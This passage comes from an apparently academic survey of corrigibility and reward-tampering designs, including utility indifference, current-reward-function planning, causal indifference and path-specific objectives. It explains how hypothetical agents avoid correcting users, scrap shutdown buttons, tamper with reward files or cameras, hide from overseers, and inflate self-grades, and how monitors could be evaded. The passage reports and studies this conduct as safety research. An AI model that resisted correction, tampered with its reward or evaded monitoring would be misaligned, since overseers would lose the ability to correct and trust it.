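An adult would pass an ID check and a minor would fail, so $I_Y$ is the probability that the customer is an adult. The expected reward for serving a drink becomes $2I_Y-1$. For someone who looks under age, $I_Y$ is $\tfrac13$, so serving loses $\tfrac13$ on average, with or without a wristband. The wristband no longer adds the 0.993 it used to, and the remaining penalties favour withholding it. The robot never has to carry out the default policy, which would earn an average of −1.

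The change removes a motive, but it doesn't make the robot better at judging age. About a third of the people who look 18 are minors, and the robot will still give them wristbands. The robot also no longer uses the real wristband to decide whom to serve. If the manager cut the wristband off a drunk adult, the robot would keep serving him, because he would have passed an ID check at the door.

The causal counterfactual keeps the real event in charge. The designers look for two unriggable events, $Y_1$ and $Y_0$, such that $Y_1$ can occur only together with $X$, and $Y_0$ only without it. Formally, after every history $h$,

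$$I_{Y_1}(h)\le\min_\pi I_X^\pi(h),\qquad I_{Y_0}(h)\le\min_\pi\bigl(1-I_X^\pi(h)\bigr),$$

and the reward is $I_{Y_1}R_1+I_{Y_0}R_0$, where $R_1$ is the reward intended for $X$ and $R_0$ the one for its absence. Each event must also be independent of its reward. At the venue, the random human check supplies both events. Let $Y_1$ be "a human checked and found an adult" and $Y_0$ "a human checked and found a minor". Serving earns 1 in the first case, loses 1 in the second, and counts for nothing if nobody checked.

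When the robot at the bar sees a wristband, it can rule out $Y_0$, because the human would have removed the wristband in that case, so serving can only help. If there is no wristband, it can rule out $Y_1$, and serving can only hurt. The robot therefore serves only people with wristbands, as intended. At the door, however, it gains nothing by handing one out. For someone who looks under age, the later drink is worth $\tfrac1{300}$ on average whether or not the robot gives them a wristband, because the drink earns a reward only if a human checks and finds an adult.

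This works only if the robot never learns for certain that nobody checked. If it saw that the human inspector had gone home, both indicators would be zero and it would have no reason to care about wristbands.

### Disbelief and transition

To make an agent act as if an unriggable event $Z$ will never happen, the designers fix its reward at a constant $c$ whenever $Z$ occurs:

$$R'=c\,I_Z+(1-I_Z)\,R.$$

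A gambler who will receive the same fixed sum after heads, whatever he has bet, accepts any odds on tails, just as he would if he were certain the coin would land tails. The agent cannot change the first term of $R'$, since $Z$ is unriggable, so only the worlds without $Z$ affect its choices. If $Z$ is "no human checks" in the venue example, the robot behaves as if a human will check everybody and hands out wristbands honestly, although its beliefs about the actual frequency of checks stay correct. The coin-flipping agent with the mechanical arm shows why the theorem needs $Z$ to be unriggable.

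The seamless transition brings back the compensation of 2010 and 2015. Suppose the agent should maximise $R$ up to time $t$ and $R'$ afterwards. Just after the change it receives a one-off corrective reward

$$C=V^*(R,h_{t+1})-V(R',\pi_A,h_{t+1}),$$

where $V^*$ is the most it could have expected under the old reward, and $V$ is what it does expect under the new one with its own policy $\pi_A$. Before the change, every gain the agent arranges for itself under $R'$ reduces $C$ by the same amount. The robot at the door can thus maximise $R_a$ and the robot at the bar $R_d$. An extra wristband adds 1 to the later drinks and takes 1 off the correction.

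With the probabilities above, the expected values for an attendee who looks under age come out as follows.

| Reward | Hand over a wristband | Withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Original sum | +0.987 | 0 |
| Policy counterfactual | −0.007 | 0 |
| Causal counterfactual | −0.003 | 0 |
| Effective disbelief | −0.003 | 0 |
| Seamless transition | −0.007 | −0.003 |

All four repairs reverse the decision, but only by tiny margins, because they remove the large unwanted motive and the decision then depends only on the small penalties. Without the penalties, the robot would have had little or no reason to prefer honest wristbands.

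Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the corrective reward has a weakness, because an agent would neither gain nor lose anything by deleting it. They suggest cancelling slightly less than all of the new reward, which gives the agent a small reason to keep the correction. Armstrong had a similar worry in 2010 about an AI that rewrites itself. He expected it to preserve its indifference in most cases, but warned that it might defeat the purpose of that indifference through other changes, such as valuing defection more highly in worlds where the random event never happens.

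### Neglect of the event and of what comes after

A drawback of indifference is that an agent that plans as if nobody will press its shutdown button also makes no preparations for a press. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is about to write control software for heavy machinery. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but it won't if doing so would lower $U_N$ even slightly, no matter how low a shutdown that leaves them running scores on $U_S$. The compensation $f$ fully offsets the loss in $U_S$, so that loss doesn't affect the agent's choice. The same reasoning applies to any successor the agent builds.

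The office-cleaning robot has a version of this problem. Suppose its designers add compensating reward so that it expects the same total with its camera shutter open or closed. It no longer gains by blinding itself, but it also has no reason to keep the shutter open, and may well close it to protect the lens from dust.

One reply is a variant called causal indifference. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, attribute it to Jessica Taylor and describe it as a special case of path-specific objectives, which ignore chosen causal routes from action to reward. Let $H=1$ stand for "carry on" and $H=0$ for "shut down". The agent maximises

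$$\mathbb{E}[R^N\mid do(H=1)]+\mathbb{E}[R^S\mid do(H=0)],$$

where $R^N$ is the normal reward, $R^S$ the reward for a proper shutdown, and $do$ means that the instruction is set from outside, whatever the agent has done to influence it. Both instructions count with fixed weights, so the agent can't gain by making one of them more likely, yet it does better if it is ready for both. Suppose that making the heavy machinery stoppable costs 1 unit of normal reward, and that a shutdown which leaves it running costs 10. The causally indifferent agent installs the stop function. Under the correction of 2015, an agent would refuse to install it even at a cost of 0.01.

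An agent that does not interfere with the instruction may still leave its overseer badly informed. *Human Control* gives the example of a chatbot rewarded for the time a person spends with it. Safe control requires the person to ask it to stop whenever stopping would be better, but neither kind of indifference rewards the chatbot for telling her what she needs to know. Carey and Everitt prove that both methods work under certain conditions, but one condition is that indifference already leaves the human vigilant, which is much of what needs to be shown. They also offer an algorithm that guarantees vigilance as a constraint, but it needs access to the human's true utility function, and they concede that anyone with that access could simply build an agent to maximise the function.

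### Small gains that defeat the button

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found one simple version of utility indifference brittle. In his model, programmers make a sign error in the agent's reward function 10% of the time. In half of those cases, the faulty agent will do damage worth −50 to the human unless somebody stops it. The agent obeys a shutdown command whenever it is in a "button state", and it receives as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. But it can take a route that avoids the button state. If this detour slightly reduces its reward, the agent goes through the button state, where the human can stop it, and she comes out ahead on average. If the detour slightly increases its reward, the faulty agent takes it, and the damage lowers the human's average outcome by 2.5, more than the best possible gain of 2 can offset. Avoiding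 the button state could plausibly bring the agent a small extra reward, since the shutdown mechanism's parts or computing time may be useful for something else.

The defect is closely related to the neglect of successors. An agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button won't spend resources to destroy it, but will scrap it for a small gain. Carey considers a stricter version that keeps the agent indifferent at every moment, so that the detour offers no advantage either. The agent then has no preferred action, and its behaviour is undefined. If the human breaks the ties, the agent defers to her wherever shutdown is possible, and she loses most of the benefit of its autonomy. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a slight incentive for the agent to keep it.

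Later proposals supply such an incentive in different ways. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks a working switch strictly above the task, so no amount of task reward can make removing the switch worthwhile. This prevents removal for a trifling gain, but Soares and colleagues had already warned against preserving shutdown above all else, because an agent might then use large amounts of resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

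Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives the agent a free option to refuse any change to its goal, and then pays it as if it had refused, plus a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting. For a base action $a$ in state $s$, the reward is

$$R_C=Q(s,a\text{ while refusing})+\delta\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{accept}],$$

where $Q$ is the long-term value under the original goal. The agent maximises only this immediate reward. Because refusing is free, an agent with the original goal would never go out of its way to disable the update signal, so such detours score badly under $R_C$ as well. The bonus then tips the choice towards accepting. Hudson reports that the method works in gridworlds (small simulated mazes), and that a version applied through the prompt made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down. But the paper grants that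 the method does not strictly discourage blocking updates when blocking costs nothing, so engineers must make sure that it costs something. Carey's agent, which profits from the parts of its button, would still be a problem.

### The event in the agent's model

The 2017 constructions all assume that the agent knows the true world model $\mu$. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that where the agent's estimate differs from the truth, the calculations must use the estimate. Otherwise, if the designers compensate an agent for a loss of 75 when it expects to lose 85, it still expects a net loss of 10 and has an incentive to prevent the event.

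However, this makes the meaning of the event depend on the agent's beliefs. Suppose the venue robot wrongly believes that every minor carries a perfect fake ID. Then it thinks everyone would have a wristband under the default policy, so $I_Y$ is always 1 and it serves drinks to everyone. The robot is still indifferent and has no motive to rig anything. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called for designers to specify the variables they care about in the world itself, but here the event is defined through the agent's model.

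Armstrong had seen part of this difficulty in 2010. He doubted that people could sort possible worlds into the groups his formula requires, and he thought it potentially dangerous to leave the sorting to the AI. As partial reassurance, he proved that an AI can start with coarse groups and refine them later without making its earlier calculations wrong. He also suggested that people with a cruder version of the AI's utility function could check that the two sides still balance. This check would catch an error in the compensation but not the venue robot's mistake about fake IDs, because that robot's calculations are correct for the world it believes in. Q-learning avoids the problem in the warehouse because it needs no world model and the designers build the interruption directly into the agent. However, the event in that case is only a forced change of policy that the designers control.

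## Planning with the current reward function

Under Armstrong and O'Rourke's seamless transition, an agent receives a one-off compensating reward when its reward function changes, so that it neither resists the change nor prepares for it. An agent that plans ahead can do without this compensation if it scores every future it predicts with its current reward function, including futures in which that function has changed. Altering the function then doesn't raise its score. Everitt and colleagues call this design current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function, and analysed it in their paper on reward tampering, released in 2019 and revised in 2021.

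### A reward function that can change

The computer that stores a generalist agent's reward values is part of the agent's environment, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. Everitt and colleagues therefore model the reward function as something that can change. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, and let the reward parameter $\Theta_t$ determine which reward function is in force. The observed reward is

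$$R_t=R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

For the cleaning robot, $S_t$ would include the mess in every room, and $\Theta_t$ might be a file listing how many points the robot loses for each kind of mess. Another parameter, $\Theta_*$, represents the reward function the designers have in mind, so $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$ is the intended reward. The next value, $\Theta_{t+1}$, may depend on $\Theta_t$, $\Theta_*$, the state and the agent's action $A_t$, which allows for both corrections by the user and tampering by the agent.

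An action can now affect later reward along two paths:

$$A_1\to S_2\to R_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2.$$

Cleaning affects the reward through $S_2$, and rewriting the points file affects it through $\Theta_2$. By the path rule for influence diagrams, a standard agent may have a control incentive over $\Theta_2$. It has no such incentive if, for example, the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

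The paper's running example is a small grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Each of the two parameters is $+1$ or $-1$ and flips when the agent steps on that parameter's tile on the grid. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, and if the agent visits the user's tile, the parameters take the values she intends. They start out reversed, so the agent earns reward for rocks. A standard agent sets both parameters to $+1$ and collects both diamonds and rocks.

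### Scoring the future with today's function

At time $k$, a standard agent that plans up to a final step $m$ picks the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

whereas a current-RF agent uses

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The sums differ only in the subscript of $\Theta$. When the agent chooses $A_k$, $\Theta_k$ is already fixed, so the agent can't influence it. The agent may be able to influence later parameters, but they no longer appear in the score.

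The grid has one diamond and two rocks. Suppose the agent flips the diamond parameter and then moves all three objects into the goal area. The standard sum of rewards then grows by 3 for every step they stay there. A current-RF agent evaluates the same outcome with the starting parameters, which give $2-1=1$ per step. It gains nothing by flipping the parameter, because it could get 2 per step by collecting only the rocks.

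To compute this, the agent needs a model that predicts future states. It must also be able to evaluate the current reward function on those predicted states, which Everitt and colleagues call query access. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that the method is easiest to implement when the agent knows the reward parameter. An agent that learns only from the rewards it receives can't tell whether a higher reward came from more diamonds or from a changed parameter.

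Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, report an experiment on a variant of the grid where the agent can change the reward rule by pushing around the words on the floor that make it up. The rule initially rewards diamonds, but there are more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word and collect rocks. The current-RF agent left the word alone. It received less reward but was much better at collecting diamonds.

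That agent learned one value function for the number of rocks in the goal area and another for the number of diamonds, rather than planning with a model. The current rule determined which one it maximised. If the agent pushed the reward word by accident, it would switch to rocks. This approach requires a short list of possible goals, each with its own value function. According to the post, most model-based algorithms should be fairly easy to convert, and model-free ones harder.

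### Anticipating a change of objective

A current-RF agent may pursue a different objective at each step. It could push rocks into the goal area and then, after the user corrects its reward function, push them out again to make room for diamonds. This behaviour is called time-inconsistent (TI). Everitt and colleagues distinguish TI-considering agents, which predict that their future actions will serve whatever reward function they have by then, from TI-ignoring agents, which plan as if they would keep pursuing the current one.

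The TI-considering agent has a reason to protect its reward function. Let $V_k(\Theta')$ be the total reward, scored with $\Theta_k$, that it expects if its later actions are optimal for $\Theta'$. A policy that is optimal for $\Theta_k$ scores at least as well under $\Theta_k$ as any other policy, so

$$V_k(\Theta_k)\;\geq\;V_k(\Theta')\quad\text{for every }\Theta'.$$

The agent therefore does best if its later self has the same reward function. In the diagram, the incentive lies on the path $A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3$, where $R_3$ is scored with $\Theta_1$, so $\Theta_2$ matters only through the actions it leads to. On the grid, if the agent visits the user, its later self will collect the diamond, which is worth $-1$ per step by the starting parameters. If it avoids her, its later self will collect two rocks, worth $+2$. So it walks around her, and would take quite a long detour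 to do so.

For the TI-ignoring agent, neither the score nor the predicted states depend on $\Theta_{k+1}$ or any later parameter. It computes

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)\,\Big|\,S_k,\pi\Bigr]$$

for each policy $\pi$, assuming that it will follow $\pi$ to the end. No path leads from its action through a future parameter to its reward, so it has no incentive to preserve the reward function or to change it. It sets out to collect rocks, passes the user on the way, and from then on plans with the corrected parameters and collects the diamond.

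If the goal area has room for all three objects, the three agents end up as follows.

| Agent | Final parameters (diamond, rock) | Collects | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1, +1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering current-RF | −1, +1 | Rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring current-RF | +1, −1 | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

The TI-considering agent tampers only by avoiding the user, yet it has the worst result by the designers' standard. The TI-ignoring agent does well partly because the user's tile is directly below its starting tile and there is a wall to the right. If the user had been in a far corner, the agent would have had no reason to visit her and would have gathered rocks.

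### Protection against correction

Everitt and colleagues trace the idea of an agent judging changes to itself by its current goals to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2007, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. Bill Hibbard proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent which modifies itself only for a strict gain in expected value will not modify its utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues strengthened this result in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) by proving that all optimal policies of a suitably designed agent are essentially non-modifying, whereas Hibbard had shown only that one such policy exists.

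An agent that plays chess through a text interface illustrates the danger of self-modification. The designers want good moves, but because of a bug the agent can type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. An agent that scores the future with its future utility function will type the command, and afterwards it only has to stop people from changing the function back. An agent that scores the future with its current function won't type the command if it foresees that it would then stop trying to win. If it wrongly assumes that it would keep playing well, the command will seem harmless. *The Veto Variable* describes this last case as a risk of self-modification through indifference.

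The 2016 paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent both anticipates the consequences and uses its current utility function. This favours the TI-considering design, although on the grid that agent avoids the user and collects rocks. The two results are consistent because the 2016 paper treats the agent's initial goal as the one worth keeping. If that goal is wrong, an agent that protects it also keeps the user from fixing it. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues leave the choice of design open, saying it depends on whether shielding the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

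The 2019 version of their paper accordingly distinguishes weak from strong corrigibility. A weakly corrigible agent has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also maintains the user's ability to do so, for example by repairing a broken communication channel, and avoids hard-to-reverse changes that the user might later object to. TI-ignoring agents are only weakly corrigible. If such an agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop, it will do so even when the user is about to change the reward function to no longer reward diamonds. Soares and colleagues found a similar neglect in agents indifferent to their shutdown button.

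Some learning algorithms adapt to changes in their actions, and some ignore them, without anyone designing them to. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose chosen actions aren't always carried out, because a supervisor overrides them or an actuator breaks. Evolution strategies, which try out variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward, take such modifications into account. An agent trained this way may learn to hide from its overseer or disable an off switch. It may also learn to avoid triggering the override, for instance by making its policy look interpretable when it isn't. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa of Orseau and Armstrong ignore all such modifications, not only interruptions, whereas ordinary Sarsa adapts to them.

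This corrected an earlier guess that the distinction was between off-policy algorithms like Q-learning, which learn about a policy other than the one they are following, and on-policy ones like Sarsa. The drawback is that an algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores damage to the agent, so the prospect of losing actions won't lead a robot trained by Q-learning to avoid wrecking its own arm.

Based on this work, Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some variants of Sarsa naturally TI-considering. But a Q-learning agent can still tamper with its reward. If it learns from the observed reward, it will learn that stepping on a parameter tile increases that reward. Ignoring future changes to its objective helps only if the agent also evaluates the future with its current reward function.

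### Private, uninformative and state-based

The claims about the two kinds of agent need up to three assumptions, each of which removes certain arrows from the diagram. The reward function must be *private*, meaning that $\Theta_t$ has no direct effect on the state of the world. It must be *uninformative* about what will happen in the world:

$$P(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t,\Theta_1,\dots,\Theta_t)=P(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t).$$

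The reward must also be *state-based*, meaning that the reward for a future moment depends on the state at that moment and not on which reward function is in force then.

Privacy fails if others can read the agent's reward function and act on what they find. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that changes its function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. Suppose the cleaning robot needs the security guard to unlock a room, and the guard does so only for robots whose points file penalises broken vases. The robot may add that penalty to get into the room, even though its current function doesn't penalise broken vases. Both kinds of agent then have a reason to tamper, because $\Theta$ affects the score through the state of the door.

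A TI-considering agent may also tamper when the reward function carries information. For example, the supervisor may know which rooms will host meetings tomorrow and raise the points for cleaning them whenever she has to restore the file. The robot could scramble the file and infer tomorrow's schedule from the restored version. A TI-ignoring agent assumes that its later self won't see later versions of the file, so it expects no benefit from scrambling it. This is why the result for TI-ignoring agents needs only the other two assumptions.

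A well-meant safety measure can break the state-based assumption. If the designers add a penalty for every day the points file differs from the original, that penalty becomes part of the current reward function. The future file then affects the reward directly, so even a TI-ignoring robot has an incentive to lock the supervisor out of the file. The 2016 paper on self-modification considered punishing all such changes but found that its result did not require it. Punishing changes also discourages useful ones, such as faster code that behaves the same.

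Everitt and colleagues concede that many settings will not fully meet the assumptions. Privacy seems to me the hardest of the three to satisfy for a system that works among people, since anyone who can predict the system's goals may treat it differently as a result.

### Reward functions learned from people

Designers often cannot write $\Theta$ down, so they let the agent infer it from what people tell it. A numerical example in the 2019 version of the paper shows how current-RF optimization applies in this case. The user wants diamonds, and an expert has told the agent so. The agent can take two more actions. A search for a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, and a search for a rock always succeeds. The agent can also consult a fool, who answers "rock" to every question. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it gathers the object named in the latest answer.

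Searching for diamonds twice has an expected reward of $0.25+0.25=0.5$. Asking the fool and then picking up a rock earns 1 for certain, so a standard agent asks the fool. A TI-ignoring agent scores both plans using its current answer, "diamond". Asking the fool and picking up a rock is then worth 0, so the agent searches for diamonds.

Such an agent still makes no provision for future answers. Everitt and colleagues consider an alternative, direct learning, in which the agent tries to maximise the intended reward itself and treats everything people tell it as evidence about $\Theta_*$. By the rules of probability, its expected belief after seeing the evidence equals its belief beforehand, whatever policy $\pi$ it follows:

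$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(\Theta_*=\theta\mid\text{data})\mid\pi\bigr]=P(\Theta_*=\theta).$$

The agent therefore can't plan to push its beliefs in a convenient direction. If it knows that the fool always says "rock", his answer doesn't change its beliefs. On the grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to see her as soon as possible, wherever she stands.

The weak point is how the agent interprets the evidence. The designers must specify how likely each answer is for each possible $\Theta_*$, because the agent never observes $\Theta_*$ and so can't learn this from experience. A common choice is to assume that people act more or less rationally to get what they want, but this doesn't describe answers the agent has corrupted. If the robot blocks the supervisor's view and the specification leaves out blocked views, the robot will treat her high ratings as real evidence that the office is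 clean. The policy counterfactual avoids this specification by scoring with the reward function that would have resulted from a safe default policy, but it requires accurate predictions about events that never happened. Under either method, the agent may still go too far in seeking information, for instance by forcefully interrogating the user.

### Tampering with the inputs

An agent can increase its reward without changing its reward function by corrupting the function's input. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. To model this, they let the observation depend on a changeable parameter, $O_t=O(S_t;\Theta^O_t)$, and compute the reward from observations. The unwanted path is now $A_1\to\Theta^O_2\to O_2\to R_2$.

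In the paper's second grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens, by visiting a special tile. It gets the highest observed reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. An agent that uses the same camera to find its way has a reason not to do this, because the fake diamonds obstruct its view. It loses that reason if the reward function has its own camera.

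Scoring the future with the current observation function would remove the path, by analogy with $\Theta_k$, but the 2019 version explains why this is impractical. The reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer, so designers can give the agent access to it. The relation between the whole world and a camera image is far more complex, and nobody can give it to the agent as a program.

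One proposed remedy is a reward that depends on the full history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, designers could in principle reward only histories that follow it. On the second grid, that means rewarding the agent for going up one tile, then right one tile, then stopping. But designers who know the right policy that precisely could program it directly. The proof therefore shows that a suitable reward function exists, but it doesn't help designers find a useful one.

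Hibbard's proposal to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world is more promising. A model-based agent summarises its past observations in a belief state $B_t$, from which it predicts what it will see next. An agent that has taped a picture over its lens can still represent that no diamond is there, because doing so helps it predict what it will see when the picture comes off.

Retraining the predictive model can also change the objective. One model might encode "90% likely to be a diamond" as $(0.9,0.1)$, and a retrained model might encode the same belief as $(0.1,0.9)$. A reward function that maps these numbers to rewards in a fixed way would then encourage the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering agent may therefore protect its predictive model from further training, whereas a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence the model if it is private and the reward function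 is fixed.

The agent also has no reason to delude itself into believing there are more diamonds. It chooses actions using its *current* beliefs about future states, and it currently believes that self-delusion wouldn't put any diamonds in the goal area. This argument treats the planner and the predictive model as one agent. In practice, a planner often finds plans that exploit errors in its model, so the predicted reward is high but the results are poor. Everitt and colleagues expect this to make an agent ineffective more often than dangerous.

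The remedy works only if the reward function reads the belief state correctly. Otherwise the agent can seek out beliefs that the reward function misreads. The observations must also reveal, at least sometimes, whether the task is done. In a large neural network, it is also hard to find the part of the internal state that represents actual diamonds rather than pictures of diamonds.

Researchers have since observed language models tampering with a measurement. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) derives conditions under which manipulating the measurement strictly beats doing the task, then tests models that grade their own work. The models graded themselves in every experimental condition, but the grade determined the reward only in some. They gave themselves higher grades when those grades determined the reward, which suggests that control over the reward is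 a cause of the inflation, separate from any general tendency to grade themselves generously.

### From the objective to the trained network

Everitt and colleagues restrict their analysis to outer alignment, which concerns whether training optimises the right objective. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained system pursues that objective. For the planners in their pseudo-code, the gap between the specified objective and the one pursued is small, because the planners go through the possible policies, add up $R(S_t;\Theta_k)$ for each and return the one with the highest total. A neural network trained by reward has no line of code that someone could inspect to see which objective it pursues.

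If the reward function never changes during training, then $\Theta_t=\Theta_k$ at every step and the two sums are equal in every run, so the rewards can't be used to tell which sum the network has learned to pursue. The difference would appear only when the network first had a chance to alter its reward function. Training on runs in which the function can change would distinguish the two sums, but only for the kinds of change that occur in those runs. The experiment with the words on the floor avoids this problem because its designers built the switch between the two value functions into the program.

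Current-RF optimization also does not fix a bad reward function. The Atari agent that exploited a frozen reward model would still exploit it, since the model never changed.

A rough practical counterpart is to score each finished run with a saved copy of the grader. Editing the live grader during a run then doesn't raise the agent's score, provided the agent can't reach the copy. This protection matters more for agents that rewrite their own supporting code, or harness. As *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains, such agents carry modified components over from one iteration to the next, so a single act of tampering can persist and compound. Scoring each revision with the previous harness would follow the logic of $\Theta_k$. But a developer who wants the harness to improve must eventually adopt the new version, and $\Theta_k$ provides no way to tell whether that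 version is sound.

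## Objectives that ignore effects passing through chosen variables

An agent that plans with its current reward function ignores any effect its actions have on its score through later changes to that function. Designers may also want it to ignore effects that pass through other variables, such as a user's opinions or a supervisor's standards. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general method in which designers name certain variables and the agent pursues its reward as if its actions couldn't change them. This method is probably the closest formal counterpart to the variable indifference of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

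### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world into a robust part $S$ and a delicate part $Z$. A part is delicate if it is subtle (a reward for it is hard to specify) and manipulable (deliberate influence on it can easily do harm). A person's political beliefs are an example.

They give five reasons why a variable may be subtle. Its values may have no proper ethical ranking, or it may be wrong to write one down, as with political views. A ranking may exist but be too vague for anyone to trust the designers' description of it. The designers may be unable to enforce the reward. For example, if $Z$ is the reward code, an agent that rewrites the code may also delete the penalty for rewriting it. The reward may be illegal, as when rewarding an agent for moving an asset's price could amount to market manipulation. Finally, the designers may leave a variable alone because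 of how they have divided up the work, much as judges apply the law without weighing the political consequences.

Leaving $Z$ out of the reward formula doesn't solve the problem. For example, a recommender rewarded only for clicks may still get more clicks by changing its users' opinions.

### Scoring an action with substituted values

The method relies on a kind of counterfactual that *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains with the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online. This could change test results by changing attendance or in other ways. To isolate the effect through attendance, one asks how students would do if the lecture took place in person but drew the attendance it would have had online. This combines two situations that can't both occur. Farquhar and colleagues instead use this kind of counterfactual to keep every effect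 of an action except those that pass through $Z$.

To score a candidate action $a$, the designers first choose a default action $\bar a$ and a policy $\pi$ that they expect the agent to follow afterwards. They then work out $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$, the values that the delicate variables would take, now and later, if the agent took the default action. Finally they compute the total reward $\mathcal{U}$ that would follow from $a$ with those values put in place of the real ones:

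$$\text{score}(a)=\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

Suppose the office robot's supervisor will rate the office tomorrow as $10-zs$, where $s$ is the amount of mess and $z$ is her strictness. Her strictness is delicate. The robot can do nothing, clean, or show her pictures of much filthier offices. Doing nothing is the default action and leaves her strictness at 1. Cleaning makes her stricter, because she gets used to a tidy office, and the pictures make her less strict.

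| Action | Mess | Real strictness | Real rating | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Clean | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Show pictures | 6 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 4 |

An ordinary agent shows her the pictures. If the calculation holds her strictness at 1, showing the pictures doesn't raise the score, so the robot cleans. It cleans even though this will make her stricter, because the score leaves out that indirect effect too.

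Proposition 1 of the paper covers the general case. It concerns the causal influence diagram that remains after deleting, from the moment of decision onward, every arrow from an action or the robust state into a later delicate variable. By the proposition, this cut diagram admits no control incentive over $Z$, and its path-specific objective equals the score above, up to a constant. The first claim follows from the path rule, since no directed path now leads from the action to $Z$. An agent that maximises the score behaves optimally for the cut diagram, so its incentives are the ones in that diagram.

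The incentive comes back if the substituted values $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ depend on anything the action can affect. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three sources for these values. A policy baseline simulates how the delicate variables would develop under a trusted default policy. A state baseline uses a rule of thumb for how they usually develop. A fixed state, the crudest option, holds them at their present values, which is reasonable if they change slowly.

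Several earlier designs are special cases of these objectives. Planning with the current reward function is a fixed-state intervention on the reward function, and so is rewarding a recommender according to a frozen model of its user. Rewards that depend on what would have happened under a default policy use a policy baseline. Decoupled approval, which gives feedback on an action other than the one taken, also uses a policy baseline, with the agent's own policy as the default.

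### The ice cream and the person on the path

In a small test environment, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream. If it takes the long way, the ice cream melts before it arrives and is worth only 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself but opens the short way.

Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and use the fixed-state baseline. In the calculation, the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so the short way is worth 0 and the agent takes the long way. To check the result, they compute a corrected reward that includes a penalty of 11 for barging. The agent never sees this reward. By that measure, the ordinary agent gets $-1$ and the path-specific agent gets 1.

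The method is meant for cases in which nobody can say what the penalty should be, although in a case this simple designers could have added the penalty to the reward. The method also differs from a rule against changes to $Z$, because if the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent notices and takes the short way. When the agent made a random move a tenth of the time, it sometimes barged by accident and then took the short way. It averaged 1.43 in ordinary reward and 0.9 in corrected reward. Taking the short way after an accident is sensible because it brings the corrected total to $-1$, whereas the long way would bring it to $-10$.

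The payoffs also show a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. Barging and then taking the long way scores 1, the same as taking the long way at once, because the calculation ignores the person's new position. Any preference for finishing sooner breaks this tie in the person's favour. But if the person dropped a coin worth 0.1 when pushed, the agent would barge to get it. At its next decision the person would already be in the river, so the agent would treat that position as fixed and take the short way for 10. Carey's 2017 agent, which scraps its shutdown button for a small gain, has the same weakness.

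### Recommenders that make their users predictable

The larger experiment uses a simulated news site from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). At each step a user arrives, a recommender picks a type of article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. User types that see articles they like come back more often, and users become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. A recommender can therefore become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making them easier to predict.

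Krueger and colleagues distinguish an incentive that is *present*, because some behaviour would improve performance, from one that is *revealed*, because the learner would learn that behaviour. A recommender that learns only from the current step gets no feedback on how its choices affect later users, so the incentive to change them stays hidden. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, so a recommender that scores well because it has made its users predictable gets copied.

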